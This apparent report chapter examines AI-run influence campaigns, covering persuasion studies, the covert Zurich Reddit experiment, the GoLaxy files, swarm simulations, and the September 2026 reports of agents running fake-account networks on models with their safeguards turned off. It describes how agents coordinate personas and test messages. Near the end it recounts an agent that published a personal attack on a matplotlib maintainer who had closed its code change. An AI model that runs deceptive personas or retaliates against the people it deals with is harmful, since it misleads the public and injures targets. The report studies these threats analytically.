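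A chatbot that knows a user's views may still get no chance to argue against them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot for everyday use. They instructed it to argue against some users' known positions on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, 40% of those users never had a conversation that mentioned the subject, even though the researchers had added suggested topics and an economics story to the app to encourage one. Overall, the chatbot barely changed opinions.

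### What tailoring added in experiments

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people in the United States for ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

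GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had the six personal facts. Participants who debated this version had 81.2% higher odds of coming to agree more with their opponent's side than those who debated a human without personal information. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time.

The 81.2% figure reflects two changes, replacing a person with a machine and giving the machine a profile. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the profile isolates the effect of the data. The odds were 48.7% higher with the profile, with a 95% range from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The original article called this difference statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error, and now state that the comparison can't establish an advantage for personalisation. People who received the six facts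 did no better than people who didn't, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use them.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of tailoring much more precisely in their UK study of 76,977 people. They tried three methods. First, they put the person's starting opinion, and their reasons for it, into the model's prompt. Second, they trained models further on conversations labelled with people's opinions and nine demographic and political facts. Third, they trained a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which of several draft replies would most persuade that person. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to the effect of a conversation (95% range 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point, considerably less than other changes added.

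| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power (estimate) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using a reward model to pick replies from open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Using a newer release of GPT-4o, of similar size | 3.50 |

The changes that increased persuasion tended to add more checkable claims to the conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so personal data added about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims. The claims were often wrong, and when the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

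Since 0.43 is about 5% of the average effect of 9.4 points, an operator could gain about as much by holding 5% more conversations as by collecting a profile of everyone. If software writes the replies, the extra conversations might well be cheaper, provided people are willing to have them.

### Why the results differ

The two studies' results differ less than their headline figures suggest. In the comparison that isolates personal data, the American study's range is wide enough to include both no effect and a small effect like the British one.

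A missing comparison group can also make personalisation look more effective than it is. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three earlier experiments on political persuasion in which personalisation seemed to be the most effective strategy, but every participant had received personalised answers. When a fourth experiment added a group that received answers without personalisation, personalisation proved ineffective. Good comparisons are still scarce, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

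The data also has to be accurate. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared personalised appeals for donations with generic ones. The personalised appeals raised more money in only one of its two studies, and appeals written for the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones in both. An agent that guesses a resident's age and politics from old posts will sometimes guess wrong, and on this evidence a generic message would then work better.

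Tailoring a message can also displace its argument. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports three experiments with 618 participants. Matching messages to people's personalities had limited and inconsistent effects until the researchers held the main features of the product or action constant and varied only the style.

Finally, an agent also learns about people by talking with them. A resident who writes that the pool is a waste of money has already given the agent most of what it needs to answer her, and her age and education may add little. This is probably partly why tailoring had so little effect in the UK study, where the models without a profile could still respond to whatever people wrote. A profile may be more useful for a single message, which can't adapt to replies. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites research in which messages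 matched to people's personalities or values outperformed generic ones.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

People in these experiments know they are being studied. To avoid this, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling users. The forum has nearly four million members, and people post opinions there for others to challenge. A poster who reconsiders can award the commenter a "delta".

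According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own abstract, software randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models saw only the post. In the personalised treatment, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The third treatment used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. In each case, the software produced 16 drafts, a model chose between them in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner.

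404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that they posted more than 1,700 comments in total.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the researchers kept the 478 that were still on the forum. Personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time, generic comments 17% and comments from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters.

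The experiment is weak evidence for tailoring. If the three treatments had about 160 posts each, the personalised comments won roughly two more deltas than the generic ones. That difference could easily be chance, and reading people's histories may have contributed nothing.

The gap between the accounts and the human commenters is too large to explain by chance, but it is hard to interpret. The human figure covers ordinary users' direct replies, many of which were presumably written quickly, while the software picked the best of 16 drafts and answered only posts that suited the models' knowledge. Some comments also relied on invented personal experiences, so the false biography may have persuaded people as much as the argument did. The readers had also asked to have their minds changed, which few people do elsewhere online.

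The team told the forum's moderators about the study only afterwards. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the importance of the subject justified it. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that they also objected to the team's move towards personalisation without a further ethics review. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. Reddit made formal legal demands, and the researchers abandoned the study without publishing a full paper.

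The study did show that invented identities can last for months on a busy forum. According to the abstract, no user raised concerns that AI had written the comments. However, a researcher had read every comment before it was posted, which an operator with thousands of accounts could not practically do.

### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by an institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, monitors public opinion for businesses and the Chinese government. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link in April 2025 to 399 pages of what appeared to be GoLaxy's internal documents. Goldstein studied them with Brett Benson, a political scientist who reads Chinese, and Vanderbilt has since released them as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

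The documents describe a system that collects posts from Weibo, WeChat, X and Facebook, including 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, and builds profiles of individuals from them. *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that the company claimed to hold profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. It also claimed to track more than 2,000 other American public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. A product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, would use such data to target content at particular people.

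The two researchers gave their interpretation in a newspaper essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). They wrote that GoLaxy fits its content to a person's values, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities, and that its AI personas can then hold what looks like a conversation. They called this kind of propaganda "operational", but acknowledged that the documents contain no specific examples of such conversations.

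The documents record more ordinary uses. In Hong Kong, GoLaxy searched 180,000 Twitter accounts for participants and opinion leaders in the dispute over the 2020 national security law, then used fake profiles to answer critics. During the pandemic, it used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's policies, apparently with little effect. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, it collected profiles of more than 5,000 Taiwanese accounts and recommended messages that could exploit divisions between the parties. The Hong Kong work is evidence that GoLaxy chose whom to address, and the Taiwan work that it planned messages for groups, but neither shows a persona adapting its argument to one person. The Hong Kong campaign also began two years before ChatGPT was released, so it can't show what a modern model would do with the profiles.

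GoLaxy denied nearly all of this. It told reporters that it had built no bot network or psychological profiling tools, had done no work on Hong Kong or Taiwan and answered to no government body. It also said that its products rely mainly on open-source data and that it had not specially collected data on American officials. Reliance on open data would be consistent with the documents, which describe profiles built largely from public posts. After The Times contacted the company, it removed references to its national security work from its website. Former American officials told the newspaper that US spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence. Defense One (2025) notes that there is still no public confirmation that the Chinese government directly controls the company.

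Sources disagree about what GoLaxy can do. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, describe a company that uses its profiles to manipulate targets through adaptable personas. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, is more doubtful. She reports that researchers found that the accounts named in the files were at an early stage, that fully autonomous systems seem to be mostly in testing, and that the company struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money. Her reading fits the record better, since a company's description of its own product is weak evidence without a transcript of the product in use. Nobody has established whether GoPro ever generated and distributed targeted messages automatically, or whether any of the campaigns changed opinion. Former officials saw no evidence of GoLaxy operations inside the United States.

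### Learning from likes and replies

Likes and replies arrive within hours and cost nothing to collect, so an agent can quickly learn what draws attention. Suppose 2% of people who see a post about the pool reply, compared with 1% for a post about parking. The agent needs about 2,300 views of each kind of post to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the usual formula for comparing two rates. At 30 views a post, that is 77 posts on each subject, and the fifty personas could publish them in less than two days. The agent would have to exclude replies from its own accounts because they don't show what interests the audience.

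People can respond to a post without changing their minds. Residents may reply because the post annoyed them, and those who like it may have agreed already. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments with charity appeals in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar gap between opinions and actions in their petition experiments. One experiment compared 15 combinations of model and prompt, and the other compared eight persuasion strategies. Those that most increased support for a petition were not those that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero, although both samples are small for measuring a correlation. Arguing with facts was among the best strategies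 for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures. If signing a petition with one's own name and email address is a poor guide to changes of opinion, liking a post is probably a poor guide too.

Feedback works better when the operator wants a visible action, such as a signature or a new subscription to a channel, because the agent can count those actions directly. In the petition experiments, though, an agent would have had little to learn from feedback on signing, because all eight strategies raised it, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. The strategies' effects on opinion varied roughly tenfold, so an agent would gain far more from knowing which ones changed opinions, but it can't observe opinions.

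Better feedback can make a model more persuasive. The UK study trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations in which people had rated their agreement before and after. It made the open-weight models 2.32 points more persuasive, but added only 0.63 points for models that their developers had already refined heavily. Training models to imitate the most successful past conversations had no measurable benefit. The Zurich team's model, trained on comments that had won deltas, did about half as well as the generic treatment, although a delta is a much clearer sign of persuasion than a like. None of these experiments trained a model on likes or replies, so how much an agent could learn from those signals remains untested.

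Private conversations give an operator somewhat better evidence of persuasion, because people often explain what they think. A model could search an archive like the MEK-linked operators' for signs that somebody was changing their mind, though people also agree out of politeness or to end an argument. A campaign could instead pay for surveys like the researchers', but small improvements would be hard to detect. With 3,000 respondents instead of 76,977, the margin of error on the 0.43-point gain from tailoring would be about plus or minus one point.

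## How many agents work together with little supervision

Suppose the agent in the mayoral campaign finds that posts about swimming lessons draw more replies than posts about money. The operator, a program or the agents themselves must then decide which of the campaign's fifty personas take up the subject and when each one posts.

### Coordination and autonomy

Coordination is the extent to which accounts follow a common plan or respond to one another. Autonomy is the share of decisions that no person made or approved. A campaign can have a lot of one and little of the other. The Internet Research Agency coordinated hundreds of employees, but people made every decision. A single agent that runs unsupervised for a week has a lot of autonomy but no other agents to coordinate with.

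Coordination can make a few dozen accounts look like a crowd, while autonomy reduces the supervision a campaign needs, which matters more as the campaign grows. One person spending ten seconds on each draft could approve 2,880 posts in an eight-hour day, enough for 1,440 personas to post twice each. A larger campaign needs more reviewers or has to publish some posts unread.

The ladder below runs from the least autonomy to the most.

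| Level of autonomy | What the operator still decides | What happens in the mayoral campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each post | Whether each draft goes out | The operator reads the nurse's complaint about the pool and publishes it |
| Approving a batch | The topics and the week's queue | The operator skims 700 posts on Sunday and releases them together |
| Setting fixed rules | The accounts, subjects and timetable | A program publishes the complaint at nine o'clock, unread |
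| Delegating the choice of action | The personas and what they should achieve | The model decides whether the nurse comments, likes a neighbour's post or stays silent |
| Setting only the goal | That the candidate should lose | The agents decide that the campaign needs a nurse, and open an account for her |

The Zurich researchers approved each comment their software posted on Reddit. The Bangladeshi video system needed little supervision because it mostly followed fixed rules, which left the model few choices. An operation can also supervise some tasks more closely than others. The MEK-linked agent chose its own words in private conversations, while a committee approved other material.

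Agents take over much of the work of directing a campaign only at the last two levels. Agents that needed only a goal would remove the limit set by the ten hours of direction in the invented 100-hour campaign, but they could also pursue a bad plan for weeks.

### What Schroeder and colleagues mean by a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a highly coordinated, highly autonomous set of AI-controlled agents with five features. Investigators had already documented something like each feature, but usually in a weaker form than the paper describes.

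| Feature of a swarm | What investigators have documented | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identities and memory | Operators who kept personas consistent and reused memory files | Personas that live in a community for years and gradually change how it talks |
| Shared objectives, with varied tone and content | One story rewritten for different regions by the French agency's network | Agents that divide the work and develop rules of their own |
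| Adaptation in real time | Replies on X fitted to each user's post | Constant testing of messages, with the best ones spreading through the network |
| Minimal human oversight | Automated production and publishing on fixed rules | One operator running thousands of personas that make their own choices |
| Use of several platforms | Common before language models | Little, since operators already do this |

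Schroeder and colleagues mainly forecast that one system will have all five features at once. Their documented examples mostly concern content, such as deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Another example is the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit. They think the network is aimed at the software that gathers training text for language models. None of these examples shows agents organising themselves.

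The paper predicts that a single adversary could run thousands of personas that adapt locally and periodically synchronise with a central program. The agents might map a social network, find the communities most open to a message and join them. They might also run "millions of micro-A/B tests", comparing two versions of a message in each test and keeping the better one.

The number of tests looks optimistic. If each of the two versions in a test needs about 2,300 views, as in the comparison of pool and parking posts, a million tests would need 4.6 billion views. The nearly four million views estimated for the replies that Linvill and Warren found on X would have been enough for about 850 tests. A swarm could test larger differences with fewer views, but faster software would not bring it more readers. Schroeder and colleagues make their prediction only for cases with "sufficient signals",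 which most known operations would not have.

Defenders can't see how a hostile swarm makes its decisions, so the paper suggests that simulations may be the only reliable way to study one. Two research teams have built relevant simulations.

### Ten agents and a hashtag

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested how much agents need to know about one another before they act as a group. They built a small simulation of X with 50 accounts, all run by the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten campaign agents had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles derived from real Twitter users in the 2020 American election. Half of these users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

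Each run lasted 50 rounds. In every round, an account saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from others at random. It could then post, comment, re-share, like, follow or do nothing, and it kept a record of its past interactions. Nobody intervened during a run. The researchers compared three conditions, with three runs of each:

- Common goal: the campaign agents knew the objective but not which other accounts shared it.
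- Known teammates: they also had a list of the other nine.
- Group decisions: they had the list and met in a private channel every five rounds. There they saw how recent posts had performed, and each proposed three steps. A separate agent combined the proposals into five ranked strategies and sent these back to everyone.

| Average result | Common goal | Known teammates | Group decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
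| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Possible links between campaign agents that formed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Overlap in what campaign agents re-shared, from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts that carried the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Ordinary users' re-shares per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary users' comments per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

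Even without the list, the campaign agents mostly re-shared one another. If they had picked accounts at random, only about 18% of their re-shares would have gone to teammates, since each agent had nine teammates among the 49 other accounts. Their shared aim probably explains this, because an agent looking for posts that supported the candidate or carried the hashtag would keep finding the same few accounts.

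Orlando and colleagues claim that telling agents who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as regular meetings and votes. The list of teammates accounted for the whole gain in how tightly the agents connected. The claim is weaker for what they achieved together, since the list produced less than half of the total rise in overlapping re-shares and in use of the hashtag, and about 60% of the rise in ordinary users' re-shares. The hashtag figures are uncertain because the three common-goal runs varied widely.

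The paper is also inconsistent about what the agents were told. According to the main text, they received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but the appendix describes the known-teammates prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the experiment tested a list of names together with an instruction to cooperate, so it can't show that the names alone were enough. This makes little practical difference to defenders, since an operator can supply both in a few lines of text.

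In the meetings, the agents settled on five familiar tactics: boost posts that were already doing well, keep to a common message, approach receptive users, promote one another and repeat the same key phrases. Agents without meetings sometimes made similar choices by watching their teammates. Some explained that they had re-shared a post because several teammates already had.

Better coordination got the campaign more re-shares but did not help it reach a wider range of ordinary users. More than 80% of the users who already agreed with the campaign had used its hashtag by the time they had seen ten campaign posts containing it. Opponents needed to see many more of these posts. Re-sharing a post with the hashtag counted as using it, so use did not always mean agreement.

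Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that a network of ten agents has little room to become denser and that all the accounts ran on one model. Campaign agents also made up a fifth of the population, a far larger share than an operation could expect on a real platform.

### A thousand operators and ten thousand simulated civilians

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations at a much larger scale. It shares three authors with the swarm paper, including Schroeder. Each main run had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 campaign agents called operators, all using the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. A manager agent with no public account read summaries of the campaign and sent the operators private guidance.

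The campaign had ten phases, beginning with studying the population and designing a message. Operators then set up their presence, published, passed material along, joined conversations and amplified what was circulating. In the later phases, the material had time to sink in, the manager could revise the plan, and the result was measured. At each step, a selected agent saw a limited part of the platform and proposed one action, which a program checked before carrying it out. No person directed the operators during a run, but people had written the phases, the permitted actions and the conditions for moving on.

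The goal of one design was to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the goal of the other was to reduce trust in public institutions. The researchers ran each design 13 times and paired every run with a baseline that had the same civilians and rules but no operators or manager.

Each civilian held a score from 0 to 10 on the subject. When a civilian encountered a relevant post, a language model acting as judge rated how persuasive it was, which way it pointed and how confident the judge was in that reading. A fixed formula then changed the civilian's score:

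change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × civilian's weight × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence

Suppose a post has a persuasiveness of 0.5, the civilian's trust in the source is 0.6, the update rate is 0.1 and the judge's confidence is 0.8. With the weight, repetition and direction all at 1, the civilian's score rises by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.024. These numbers are invented, but small changes like this can add up over many posts. The same post has less effect each time the civilian sees it.

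The researchers measured "directional lift", which is how much further the average score moved towards the campaign's target than in the baseline. Lift was 0.130 points for trust in Russia, 0.132 for eating insects and 0.336 for distrust of public institutions. All three were statistically significant but equal to just 1.3% to 3.4% of the scale.

In both designs, about half of the civilians interacted with an operator, so reach doesn't explain why the institutions campaign moved scores further. In that campaign, 90% of the measured encounters changed a civilian's score, compared with about 30% for each of the other design's two subjects, trust in Russia and eating insects. By the end, 43% of the civilians' own measured posts were about public institutions, while in the other design 3% were about trust in Russia and 1% about eating insects. The designs differed in subject, direction and number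 of targets, so the results can't show which difference mattered. Civilians passed along little of the operators' material in either design.

Another run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the software works at that size. The researchers did not use this run to measure the campaign's effect.

The study also doesn't measure what coordination added. The baseline had no operators, so the lift combines the effect of having a thousand extra accounts with the effect of organising them. Separating the two would require a third condition in which a thousand operators pursued the same aim without a manager or a shared plan. Orlando and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but with only ten agents.

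The audience is the least realistic part of both simulations. A formula changes a simulated civilian's opinion, while a real reader may ignore the posts, take offence or become suspicious when many strangers suddenly post about the town hall. Olejnik and colleagues state that their figures do not estimate real-world persuasion, and they treat the judge's ratings only as measurements inside the simulator. In Orlando's experiment, the ordinary users and the campaign agents ran on the same model, which may have made the users unusually receptive to the agents' style. Neither experiment tested whether agents could get and keep accounts on a platform that was trying to remove them.

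The simulations give better evidence about the campaign agents. They show that current open-weight models can pursue a shared aim for many rounds, support one another's posts and follow a manager's guidance without human involvement.

### One model choosing for a hundred accounts

A real operation had delegated some of these choices by early 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial "influence-as-a-service" business that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. It served clients in several countries, all outside the United States, and kept a separate set of political messages for each.

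The operator gave every account a persona with a definite political alignment and used Claude to keep it consistent across the two platforms. Claude also wrote replies in the appropriate languages and prompts for image generators, and evaluated the resulting pictures. These were fairly ordinary uses of a model, but Claude also decided what the accounts should do, which Anthropic considered new.

When a real user posted something, Claude judged whether a given persona should like it, share it, comment on it or ignore it, according to the client's political objectives. The network on X that Linvill and Warren studied only posted replies. Choosing among four actions requires judging what would help the client and what the persona would plausibly do. A conservative pensioner might share a post about taxes, comment on one about hospitals and ignore a joke about football.

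This is orchestration, at the level of the ladder where the operator delegates the choice of action. People still found the clients and established what each one wanted. Anthropic called the orchestration semi-autonomous. It does not describe the personas negotiating with one another or forming a plan, so one model seems to have coordinated them by applying each client's objectives to all of that client's accounts. That is simpler than a swarm and may work nearly as well for a hundred accounts.

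The operation interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. If the total was between 20,000 and 90,000, each persona approached between 200 and 900 of them, which would have been a lot of reading for a small staff. Anthropic does not report how many accounts answered, so the figure measures effort better than it measures authentic engagement.

No post went viral, but the operator apparently wasn't aiming for that. The operator used the personas to promote moderate political views and to build long-term contact. Without data on replies or changes of opinion, nobody can tell whether this approach worked.

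Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm a link to any government. It banned the operator, which would have interrupted Claude's daily decisions.

### The campaigns reported in September 2026

An operator who runs an open-weight model does not face that interruption. The strongest claim so far about autonomous campaigns comes from *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, 18 September 2026). The article reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models, and that hundreds of these agents had opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events.

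American officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating the messages. In most cases, they said, the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse. If their account is accurate, the campaigns were near the top of the ladder, with people supplying little beyond the goal.

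The central claims about autonomy come from the officials and from security researchers with knowledge of the campaigns. The officials were not authorised to speak publicly, and the newspaper did not name them. The article, which ChinaTechNews.com reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), contains no agent logs, instructions or list of accounts that an outsider could check. It quotes experts by name, but they comment on the technology in general.

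The same sources called the campaigns crude. They attributed the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to those states and the two Israeli ones to private companies. The article names one of the companies, IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. It gives almost no detail about the Chinese campaign.

The IntelEye case is the only one in which the accused party has described its own system, and its account differs from the official one. An American security official said that the company's agents had created thousands of accounts on four platforms, which answered posts about Israel's coming election and published material for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* reports that Maor Sellek, IntelEye's co-founder, replied that the company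 had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents running on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. He said that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and that the agents left comments to boost engagement, without much success.

Both sides agree that agents controlled many accounts on real platforms, but they disagree about where the accounts came from. This affects how much autonomy the case shows, because agents that open their own accounts have taken over one of the hardest stages of a campaign. If IntelEye bought the accounts, people handled that stage for the agents, and nine in ten of the purchases still proved useless.

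They also disagree about the purpose. Sellek said that the company "does not operate influence campaigns" and was doing defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models. Posting on both sides of the Netanyahu question is consistent with an experiment that had no political aim, but also with an attempt to inflame an argument. Even if Sellek's account is true, voters read comments from undisclosed agents before an election, much as Reddit users had read the Zurich team's.

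### Meta's Iranian network

The Iranian campaign in the Times article closely resembles one that Meta disclosed a month earlier. According to the officials, agent-made accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, shared anti-Republican memes and tagged journalists and politicians. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026, and nearly 80,000 people followed them.

The network Meta disrupted, with 31 Instagram accounts and about 79,400 followers, also posed as Americans and tagged journalists and politicians. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* adds that the network included four Facebook accounts and that its personas claimed to live in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. The personas posted anti-Republican memes, along with messages about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

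Meta describes a much more modest role for the AI, which the operators used to make some of the content, including memes. Axios does not mention agents or autonomy, and it reports that the tactics weren't especially novel. The operators tried and failed to arrange collaborations with political figures and news outlets. Meta rated the network's reach as "moderate", and a spokesperson described its engagement as "meaningful but limited".

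The two reports may concern the same network, but neither makes that connection, and their resemblance isn't enough to establish it. Combining them would attach the officials' claims about autonomy to Meta's better-documented follower count, and the combined account would seem better supported than either report alone. Meta's network shows that an operation can attract a large following with a few dozen accounts and some AI-made memes. The Times article reports that agents achieved something similar, but that claim is unverified.

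Even if both reports describe the same network, they need not contradict each other. Meta can see what accounts do but not necessarily what runs on the operators' computers, so it could have missed the agents. The officials could also have called ordinary automation autonomous. A small team could run 35 accounts by hand, so autonomy would have saved some wages but would not explain the network's audience.

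The Times article does not name the second Israeli company, which may or may not be behind the Israeli network that posted automated comments before France's municipal elections. The Times quoted Meta's description of the AI in that network as "embedded within automated systems," which Meta said needed little human intervention. But Meta's account does not establish that agents opened the network's accounts or planned its campaigns.

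### How far autonomy has spread

Other evidence suggests that autonomous campaigns were still unusual in 2026. In the August report, Meta wrote that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevented full automation, much as they do in legitimate companies that adopt AI. Meta also said it had not yet seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale. The Times article is compatible with both statements if the campaigns it described were a few crude first attempts.

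*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, offers similar evidence. The company tracked inauthentic accounts linked to Russia and China and found that they posted half as much in 2026 as in 2024. The number active on X stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. Two Six concluded that the operators were probably using AI to improve their content rather than to produce more of it or create new accounts. The figures cover only accounts that the company had identified, so they could have missed a network of convincing agents. Still, a general rush to automate should have had some visible effect on the figures.

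*Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it has since replaced with more capable ones. Evaluators tested the model on two simulated campaigns and scored it against 70 criteria. Anthropic concluded that it was more capable than earlier models but needed substantial human direction for most steps. It could not effectively manage a network of personas or coordinate the delivery of content by itself. The finished model refused both tasks from the start. This protects against misuse by Anthropic's customers, but not by someone who has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model.

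This assessment seems to conflict with the simulations, in which agents on weaker models coordinated for days of simulated activity. The difference is probably that software made the simulated agents' task easier. Orlando's agents chose from a short menu of actions on a platform built for the experiment, and the IO Factory program moved the campaign from phase to phase. The officials' word "crude" would fit agents with little such support. An operator can build similar software, so a model that can't run a campaign alone may still be able to run one with that support.

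### An attack that nobody ordered

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. No campaign was behind the attack. Shambaugh described it in a blog post titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

An agent using the name MJ Rathbun had submitted a change to matplotlib's code. Shambaugh closed the request because the project wanted a human contributor who understood the work. The agent then looked into his history with the project and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It speculated that he had rejected the change because he felt insecure about competition from AI. The agent later posted an apology.

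The person running the agent later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator said nobody had ordered the attack or read it before publication, though the agent's instructions told it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. Shambaugh could not verify this account, so a person may have played a larger part than the operator admitted.

Shambaugh called the episode an autonomous influence operation, but it fits the definition used here poorly. The agent tried to turn public opinion against him, and the person responsible was hidden, but there was no organised effort, no network of accounts and no pretence that the writer was human. If the operator told the truth, the agent had the general purpose of contributing to software and chose a public attack in response to an obstacle, which shows high autonomy but no coordination.

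The harm can still resemble that of a campaign. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could harass politicians, journalists and dissidents with thousands of personas that adapt to the target's responses. Shambaugh faced one agent that had researched him and written under its own name, and he could answer it in public. If he had faced a few hundred, he would have had to work out whether they were part of a coordinated campaign or were separately owned agents reacting the same way to the same post.

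An operator who wanted such an attack would not need to name a victim, only to tell each agent to defend its work and never back down. The operator could afterward say truthfully that nobody had ordered the attack.

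## Whether larger campaigns reach and persuade more people

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh needed only one blog to do harm. Swinging an election usually takes a large audience, and much of the alarm about AI-run campaigns assumes that bigger operations will find one. The argument has four premises:

1. Automation lets an operation publish more.
2. Publishing more exposes more people to the content.
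3. Exposure changes what people believe or do.
4. Defenders don't cancel out the gain.

These premises multiply, so one weak link can undo most of a large gain elsewhere:

minds changed = posts × share that escape removal × views per post × share of views that change a mind

A tenfold rise in output does not mean a tenfold rise in influence. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that automation multiplies a campaign's posts by ten. If the increase leads the platform to remove half of them before anyone sees them, and the rest get a third as many views each because the same readers scroll past them, the campaign changes about 1.7 times as many minds as before.

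### Output before and after AI

The claim that AI increases output has the best support. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied other outlets' articles with small changes. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant. The researchers found that after the switch, the site's daily output more than doubled and it covered a wider range of subjects.

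The researchers had no similar site without AI to compare this one with, so extra money or staff could explain some of the increase. The doubling is also far smaller than the speed-up a model offers on writing alone, as one would expect if other work limited the site's output. Some operators don't use AI to publish more. The Russian and Chinese accounts that Two Six Technologies tracked posted half as much in 2026 as in 2024.

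### The nine cases of September 2026

The evidence that producing more content exposes more people to it is much weaker. Anthropic described nine influence operations in its September 2026 report and placed eight of them on the Breakout Scale.

| Operation | Known size | Category | Where the content appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio material | Four | A local FM station, Telegram channels and local news outlets |
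| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Material in six languages | Three | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards on an Iranian messaging app, and other platforms |
| Bangladeshi video operation | At least 300 stories | Three | Channels and profiles on three platforms |
| UAE-linked operation | About 300 accounts | Three | Several social media platforms |
| LKM Company's news sites | At least 8,913 articles | Two | Its own sites and accounts |
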